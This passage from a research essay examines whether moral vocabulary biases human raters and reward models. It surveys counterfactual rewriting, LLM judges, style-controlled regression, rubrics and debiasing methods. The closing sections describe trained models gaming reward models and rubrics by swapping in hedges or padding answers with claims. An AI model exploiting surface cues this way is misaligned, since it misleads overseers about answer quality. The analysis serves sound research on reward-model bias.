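Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. First, rewriting must have the same side effects whether it adds or removes the feature under study. Second, those side effects must add to the feature's effect on the reward, not interact with it. Typo fixes satisfy the first assumption because GPT-4o makes them in both directions.

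Double rewriting assumes that the side effects of the rewrites cancel, and moral wording may well violate that assumption. A model that adds moral words will probably lengthen the text and may add a new reason, such as the patient's autonomy, while a model that removes them may delete a reason. Because these side effects run in opposite directions, comparing the two versions doesn't cancel them. If the moralized versions end up 12 words longer and each extra word raises the reward model's score by 0.01, then 0.12 of the estimated effect comes from length. Double rewriting removes differences in polish well, but the researcher still has to match length and have ethicists check a sample of the pairs.

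Some texts also can't be sensibly rewritten to have the opposite feature. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it asked whether the user wanted them "frustratingly square". Adding moral words to an answer about table manners could produce something similarly strange, and a low reward for it would be weak evidence about the effect of moral vocabulary. Restricting the test to questions with real moral stakes avoids most of these cases.

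### A false alarm about moral vocabulary

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) studied how the style of training texts about animal welfare affects a language model. They tested ten features of style, including moral vocabulary. For each feature, they wrote 100 pairs of short passages, with the feature present in only one passage of each pair, and trained one copy of a model on the passages with the feature and another copy on those without it. They then measured each copy's perplexity (how badly it predicts the words of a text) on animal-welfare questions.

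Moral vocabulary and hedging seemed to have strong effects, and the other eight features had none. But the passages with moral vocabulary also contained more words about animal welfare. One passage had "moral duty" and "cruelty" where its partner had "protocol" and "contamination risk". When the researchers wrote new pairs whose two passages shared nearly all their topic words, the differences almost disappeared. The models had learned the vocabulary of animal welfare, which made texts on that subject easier to predict.

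When a test uses ratings, it is easy to mistake the effect of staying on topic for the effect of moral vocabulary. If the question is whether a zoo treats its elephants cruelly, an answer that contains "cruel" repeats a word from the question, and a reward model may score it higher just for staying on topic. The plain version should therefore have about as many topic words, such as "elephant", "chain" and "injury", as the moralized one.

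Moral vocabulary did have an effect in the researchers' later test. They wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that favored animal welfare and one that acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers shared almost all of their animal-welfare vocabulary. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds and measured how much higher the average log-probability per word or word fragment was for the first answer than for the second. Training on the passages with moral vocabulary raised this difference by 0.174 in a small Llama model and by 0.073 in a larger Mistral model, compared with training on the passages without it.

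This time the test answers had matched vocabulary, but the training passages were unchanged. In the pair about a trapped animal, one passage calls for a rescue because neglect is cruel, and the other because the animal could block and contaminate the ventilation. Because the reasons differ, the model may have learned to favor animal welfare from the reason rather than the moral words. Brazilek and Dunn were also studying what a model learns from text, so neither result shows how raters respond to moral words.

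### Can LLM judges stand in for people?

LLM judges would make the experiment much cheaper, but their preferences can differ a lot from people's. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, including jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing too eagerly with the user). They gave the same pairs to people, four reward models and three LLM judges. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The LLM judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

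The researchers compared the groups by skew, the share of pairs in which a rater prefers the version with more of the feature, and by miscalibration, the share in which a model disagrees with the human majority. Models disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of pairs overall, and reward models did so in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

For moral words, skew is a better measure than the rate of disagreement between the model and people. If people have no real preference and choose at random, even an unbiased model will disagree with them about half the time. Comparing skews avoids this problem, but 100 pairs are too few to detect a subtle effect, because the margin of error around a human skew of 50 percent is about 10 points either way.

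LLM judges can also match people on average and still disagree with them about individual arguments. Chen and Eger gave their pairs to 11 language models. In most models, as in people, the ranking usually stayed the same when the emotional tone changed, and emotion helped more often than it hurt. But the models' scores for matching people's answers on individual items were between 0.32 and 0.49, where 1 is perfect and guessing among the three possible answers gives about 0.33. For two of the models, a prompt whose example mentioned a logical fallacy made emotion hurt more often than it helped.

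### Emotional scenarios

The difference between models and people looks even larger in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026). The researchers took 4,678 everyday situations whose morality people dispute, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one, and added an emotion to each, so that one version might begin "Feeling joy" and another "Feeling remorse". Seven language models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7, and four people did the same for 100 of the situations.

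| Rater | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people, on average | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that models do. This is convincing for Qwen-3-8B, the small model with the largest shifts, but four people are too few to show a difference from GPT-5.1. With a negative emotion, one of them lowered the ratings by 0.26 on average and another raised them by 0.85. Treating the four as a sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the average shift from about −0.50 to +0.99, which includes GPT-5.1's −0.24.

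The instructions may also have exaggerated the models' shifts. The prompt included all three versions of a situation and an instruction to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability. This setup could imply that the emotions should change it.

More importantly, the study changed the scenario, not an argument about it. A person's feelings can be morally relevant, since someone who feels remorse may have understood that the act was wrong. Remorse did tend to raise the ratings, among both models and people, but a rater who responds to it isn't necessarily making a mistake. A rater who scores the landlord argument higher because it uses the word "wicked" probably is. To study the surface cue, the researchers would have to keep the scenario the same and change the wording of an answer about it.

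Testing a claim about what people prefer requires human judges. LLM judges are useful for a first pass, such as finding arguments where moral words seem to matter most. Their own response to moral words is also worth testing, because developers sometimes train models on an LLM judge's choices, as Anthropic did in 2022.

### From the reward model to the trained model

Even if the result for a reward model is clear, a test still needs to compare the language model before and after preference training. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this for the phrase "rather than" with Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They had each copy write papers from the titles and abstracts of 100 real papers. Raters and reward models both favored the phrase, but it was no more common after preference training than before.

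The copies wrote short papers and used the phrase in only a minority of them, so the test might have missed a small increase. Heavy use of the phrase appeared in recent commercial models, whose training data aren't public. The same could be true of moral words. Outsiders could then measure how much a commercial model moralizes but couldn't trace that to its preference training.

### Results that would settle the question

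The main prediction is that people choose the moralized version over the plain one more than half the time, even when ethicists find the same premises in both. Neutral additions of the same length shouldn't have this effect. The preference should also hold for more than one list of moral words, for arguments on both sides of a question, and among raters who don't share the argument's verdict.

| People | Reward model | Most likely explanation |
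|---|---|---|
| Prefer moralized version | Prefers it | Moral words are a surface cue for raters, and the reward model has learned their preference |
| Prefer moralized version | Indifferent | Moral words are a surface cue for raters, but the ratings used in training didn't pass it on |
| Indifferent | Prefers it | The reward model treats moral words as a sign of good reasoning, or its base model already favored them |
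| Indifferent | Indifferent | Moral words aren't a surface cue for either |
| Prefer plain version | Prefers it | Moral words lower ratings, and training should reduce moralizing |

Participants should resemble the raters who supplied the reward model's training data. Otherwise, a difference between the participants' judgments and the model's scores could just reflect a difference between the participants and the raters.

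To refute the claim, a study has to rule out any preference large enough to matter, because a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that people are indifferent. About 2,400 independent judgments would give a margin of error of 2 points, so a result of 50 percent would make a true preference above 52 percent unlikely. Even a 52 percent preference isn't quite negligible, since with β at 5 it would raise the odds of a moralized answer by about half.

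For the hardest test, some raters should choose between a complete argument in plain language and a flawed one that uses moral vocabulary. If they nearly always choose the complete argument, moral words matter only when the reasoning is about equally good. If they often choose the flawed one, but rarely do so when it is worded plainly, the moral words are outweighing a real mistake.

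## How to reduce the effect

Developers can try to reduce a preference for moral words when they collect people's ratings of answers, turn the ratings into scores, train the reward model, or train the language model. Researchers have tested remedies at each stage for features such as length, formatting, jargon and flattery, but apparently never for moral vocabulary. The closest test concerns emotional tone. Moral words may be harder to correct for than jargon or flattery, because good ethical arguments need some of them.

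### Scoring the reasons first

The simplest change is to have raters judge the reasons before they give an overall verdict. Raters would say whether each answer's premises are believable, whether its conclusion follows and whether it covers the considerations that matter, and then choose the better answer. A phrase like "a shameful betrayal" doesn't help answer any of those questions, so it should influence the final choice less.

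Telling raters what to look for may help on its own. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a dataset whose raters were told to focus on the substance of answers, and only 5.9 percent of their written justifications mentioned stylistic factors. But raters swayed by solemn wording may sincerely write that the answer was better reasoned, so their justifications are weak evidence of what caused their choices.

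Separate scores don't fully solve this problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer requests in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked each answer for specific errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also showed them answers written for a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant but also as less factual, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false.

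Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick overall impression, which then influences their other judgments. Moral wording could similarly make a premise seem more believable than it is. Precise instructions, several examples and trained raters would help, though the researchers expect only a partial improvement.

Breaking a judgment into parts can also lose information. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practicing lawyers assessed AI-written legal work that the researchers had produced at three intended levels of quality. Direct comparisons matched the intended order 67 percent of the time, while scores from a detailed list of criteria matched it 54 percent of the time and took more than twice as long to produce. The researchers created the levels by changing the prompt, so the better versions may also have been more polished, and the lawyers may partly have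 been responding to that. For ethical answers, it may be best to keep the direct comparison but ask the questions about reasons first.

### Rubrics for ethical answers

A rubric lists in advance what a good answer to a particular question should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets. The criteria cover identifying considerations, weighing them against each other, reasoning clearly, giving useful guidance and avoiding harmful advice.

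A good criterion rewards the reasons an answer gives. For example, an answer about hiding a fatal diagnosis from a patient might earn points for mentioning that he may want to decide how to spend his last months, whether or not it uses the word "autonomy".

To check the rubrics, experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality about 30 of the dilemmas, and the scores differed significantly between the levels. Other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics don't seem to favor one verdict. This helps because raters may like moral words mostly when they agree with the verdict.

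Rubrics can also show weaknesses that an overall mark would hide. On average, the reasoning of 14 models satisfied 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those about weighing considerations. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, since a model satisfies a negative criterion by not giving the bad advice.

Most of the cost is the experts' time. A judge that cost $1.91 to run on a test set was almost as accurate as one that cost $156, with scores of 76.3 and 77.5 out of 100.

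A rubric can still reward moral vocabulary if its criteria contain moral words and the judge looks for those words in the answer. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compared rubrics written by humans and by language models for the same dilemmas, matching criteria that made similar points. On the same answers, the judge counted the human criteria as met 81.4 percent of the time and the models' criteria 89.4 percent of the time. The human versions often added words like "honestly" or phrases like "suitable and humane".

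Zhu and Lazar also used language models to rewrite the 44 percent of human criteria that seemed too specific. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The rise shows how much scores depend on a rubric's wording, but it doesn't prove that the original criteria were wrong, because more general criteria are easier to meet. Developers should write criteria in plain language and tell the judge to accept the same point in any words. They should also check separately whether the recommendation follows from the considerations, because these rubrics don't test that.

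### Rewriting both answers in one style

Developers can have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain style before anyone rates them, so that raters can't favor one for its moral words. The rewriting costs little, but it can delete a consideration or repair a muddled argument, so the rewritten answers need the same checks as the pairs in an experiment.

The result also depends on which texts the developer uses to train the reward model. If the developer pairs the raters' choices with the original answers, the raters' taste for moral words no longer matters, but the reward model can still learn to treat those words as a sign of quality if better answers contain more of them. If the developer pairs the choices with the rewritten answers, which have about the same density of moral words, any preference for them that the reward model inherited from the base model will probably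 remain.

Rewritten answers can also help identify raters who respond to wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters equivalent items in different words. A rater who prefers an answer when it uses moral vocabulary but rejects it in plain language may be forming a preference on the spot. In such cases, the researchers suggest improving the rating task and interpreting the responses with caution.

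### Adding a style term to the analysis

Developers who already have ratings can correct for wording when they analyze them. Chatbot Arena, the public voting site later renamed LMArena, ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry model. In 2024 the site added a version that controls for style, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. With one style feature, the formula is:

log-odds that A wins = (strength A − strength B) + γ × (style A − style B)

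The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Each model has one strength, and γ measures how much a difference in style shifts the votes. A regression estimates the strengths and γ together, and the strengths then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

LMSYS controlled for length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

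To correct for moral words, an analyst could use their density as the style term. Suppose that model A's ethical answers have about 8 moral words per hundred and model B's have about 5. A wins 60 percent of the votes, which is log-odds of 0.405. If γ is 0.1:

0.405 = (strength A − strength B) + 0.1 × (8 − 5)

strength A − strength B = 0.405 − 0.3 = 0.105

A would win only about 53 percent of the votes when the two answers had the same density of moral words, and 67 percent when A's answer had six more moral words per hundred. The regression can estimate γ because densities vary from answer to answer.

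LMSYS divides the difference in each feature by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. This would work badly for moral words, because one moral word against none would count as much as ten against none. Using the simple difference in moral-word density is safer.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) corrects for emotional tone, which is the closest published correction to one for moral words. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. But in the regression that also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the raw advantage may therefore have come from longer answers or better models. Tone also differs from moral vocabulary, since an answer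 can calmly call something "unjust".

A developer could use the same idea when training a reward model, by fitting the reward plus γ × density to the raters' choices, then leaving out the density term when scoring new answers.

### When good arguments use more moral words

The main objection to this correction is that good ethical arguments may contain more moral words because they name more of the considerations that matter. An answer about hiding a diagnosis that discusses consent, autonomy and trust will probably have a higher density of moral words than one that discusses only distress. This is omitted-variable bias again, because the regression includes the words but not the considerations. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem with length, since longer answers may in fact be better.

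Suppose that moral words don't affect raters' preferences, but each relevant consideration adds 0.5 to the log-odds that they prefer an answer. Suppose also that, among answers from the same model, each extra moral word per hundred comes with 0.2 more considerations on average. The regression will then estimate γ = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, although the true effect of the words is zero. The table shows what happens if a developer corrects for this γ when the first answer has 5 more moral words per hundred than the second.

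| First answer compared with second | Raters prefer the first | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Three considerations, against one | 73% | 62% |
| Three considerations, against the same three in plainer words | 50% | 38% |

In the first comparison, the correction removes half of the log-odds advantage that the more thorough answer should have had. In the second, it creates a preference for plain wording that the raters don't have. With β at 5, training on the corrected scores would multiply the odds of the plainer answer by about 12, so the language model would learn to avoid moral words even where they are useful.

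Counterfactual pairs avoid most of this problem because both versions contain the same considerations. If raters don't care about the words, they choose each version half the time, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. Suppose instead that each extra moral word per hundred adds 0.04 to the log-odds. The regression gives an estimate of 0.14, because it includes the 0.1 due to the considerations. In counterfactual pairs that differ by 5 moral words per hundred, raters would choose the moralized version 55 percent of the time, which correctly implies an effect of 0.04 per word. A developer could estimate this per-word effect, γ, from such pairs and use it to correct the other ratings, provided the rewriting didn't change the considerations.

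### Training on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual pairs can also go directly into a reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this after measuring how often reward models disagreed with people about features such as jargon. For each feature, they looked for training pairs in which neither answer had it, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. They also mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

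| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with the human majority, average of five features | 39.4% | 32.5% |
| Average gap between models and people in how often they chose the version with the feature | 20.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Disagreement about list formatting | 12.6% | 17.3% |
| Disagreement about flattery | 40.6% | 44.4% |

Disagreement fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, and for jargon, by 17.1 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, barely changed. This is good evidence that developers can weaken a surface cue without making the reward model worse in general.

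For list formatting and flattery, however, the training overcorrected. The reward models had originally chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often than people did, so training against these features moved the models further from people's preferences. The same could happen with moral words if a developer trains against them without first checking that the reward model favors them more than it should.

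The design of the pairs makes overcorrection more likely. The answer with the added feature always loses, so the reward model can learn a penalty for the feature instead of indifference to it. A balanced set of pairs would be safer. For the landlord argument, it could include three kinds:

- The complete argument in plain words beats the flawed one in moralized words.
- The complete argument in moralized words beats the flawed one in plain words.
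- The complete argument in plain words ties with the complete argument in moralized words.

Moral words then appear equally often in winning and losing answers, so only the missing premise helps the reward model predict which answer wins.

### Teaching a reward model to ignore style

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined quality differences and ties in a method called Crome. A language model identifies what makes an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects. Training on these pairs makes the reward model more sensitive to quality. Other pairs are labeled as ties, with this loss:

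tie loss = −½ × [log P(A preferred to B) + log P(B preferred to A)]

Training reduces the tie loss, which is lowest (0.693) when the two rewards are equal and rises to 0.704 for a gap of 0.3 and 1.127 for a gap of 2. Tie labels therefore push strongly against large gaps but only weakly against small ones, so removing a slight preference for moral words might take many pairs or a higher weight on the tie loss.

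The main version of Crome pairs the tied answers with an unrelated question, which makes both equally useless. For moral words, a developer could present the plain and moralized landlord arguments as answers to a question about descaling a kettle. Srivastava and colleagues prefer this to paraphrasing because changing an answer's style can accidentally change its content.

A reward model could learn to ignore moral words in answers about kettles and still favor them in answers about ethics. This is a realistic worry because Christian and colleagues found that reward models scored words differently depending on whether the words suited the question. Developers would also need training pairs that label two wordings of a relevant answer as tied, one with moral words and one without.

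With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model, one version of Crome scored 87.8 percent on RewardBench, while ordinary training scored 81.2 percent and an earlier robustness method scored 82.5 percent. Its biggest gains over the earlier method were on safety and reasoning questions. It was sometimes worse on the two sets of chat questions, by up to 3.3 points. Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, including paraphrasing and irrelevant text. None of the changes the researchers describe added moral vocabulary.

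If moral words are a useful clue to quality, even a perfect correction makes the reward model less accurate, and the loss is larger when the model is worse at judging arguments. In the earlier example, words and quality had a correlation of 0.3, and error made up half of the variation in the reward model's estimate of quality. If the model ignored the words, the share of variation in quality that it can predict would fall from 52 to 50 percent. If error made up four-fifths of the variation in the estimate, the share would fall from 26 to 20 percent.

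### Keeping the mix of preferences stable

Some developers train a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes new answers, it or a reward model compares them, and the developers train it on the results. A slight preference can grow with each round. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tried to prevent this by keeping the mix of preferences close to the one in the original human ratings.

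Researchers used GPT-4o to infer which features, including style and tone, had probably decided each human choice. They trained classifiers to predict the relevant features for new questions, then adjusted the predictions so that each feature came up as often as in the original ratings. They gave the model instructions based on these features as it wrote new answers. In tests on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced drift toward particular features. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose about 2 points more than with a standard method of training in rounds.

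This method could limit how much training amplifies a preference for moral words, but it wouldn't remove the preference. If a moral tone decided one in ten of the original choices, the method would be meant to keep that share the same, even if the raters were wrong to care about tone. It is more suitable where people legitimately differ in the tone they like.

### When the model finds another cue

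If moral words no longer raise the reward, the language model may rely on another cue instead, such as hedging or listing several perspectives. Suppose that at first 60 percent of its answers are plain, 20 percent are moralized and 20 percent add a needless hedge, such as "reasonable people disagree". The reward model gives a bonus of 0.3 for moral words and 0.2 for the hedge, and β is 5.

| Type of answer | Before training | After training with both bonuses | After training with only the hedge bonus |
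|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 29% | 45% |
| Moralized | 20% | 44% | 15% |
| Hedged | 20% | 27% | 40% |

Removing the bonus for moral words raises the share of hedged answers from 27 to 40 percent, even though the bonus for hedging stays the same. In practice that bonus might grow too, because a reward model that can't use one sign of quality may rely more on others. Similarly, in Chatbot Arena's regressions, the coefficient for lists was 0.031 when the regression included length and 0.111 when it didn't, because the coefficient then included part of the effect of length.

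Rubrics encourage models to mention as many points as possible. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which 90 percent of a rubric's weight was on whether answers stated certain things. After training, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model had learned to write longer, less accurate answers with more claims. An answer to an ethical question could similarly name autonomy, fairness and trust without weighing any of them.

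Rubrics written by language models could make the effect worse. Zhu and Lazar compared models' rubrics with humans' and counted the criteria that had no match in the other group. Of these, 597 of the models' criteria and 103 of the humans' concerned a balanced framing of the dilemma, while 50 of the models' and 4 of the humans' concerned respect for dignity. The models had about 2.3 times as many unmatched criteria overall, which is too few to explain either difference. Training on the models' rubrics could therefore encourage a model to list perspectives and use the word "dignity".

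Changing how a rubric adds up points can reduce the effect. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that an answer to a medical question could miss the most important decision and make up the points with advice nobody asked for. Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the resulting loss in quality, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. An ethics rubric could likewise give credit for mentioning "autonomy" only if the answer also explains why autonomy matters in the case and weighs it against the patient's distress.

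*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a simpler method of removing a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model has less opportunity to exploit any particular criterion. Removing 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, and scores from a stronger judge improved by up to 3 percent on a medical test and 7 percent on a test of research questions.

Developers can check whether a correction has introduced a new cue by comparing the language model's answers before and after it. They should count hedges and perspectives as well as moral words, and have people who haven't seen the rubric judge the reasoning. If moral words become rarer and hedges more common while the reasoning stays the same, the correction has mostly replaced one surface cue with another.
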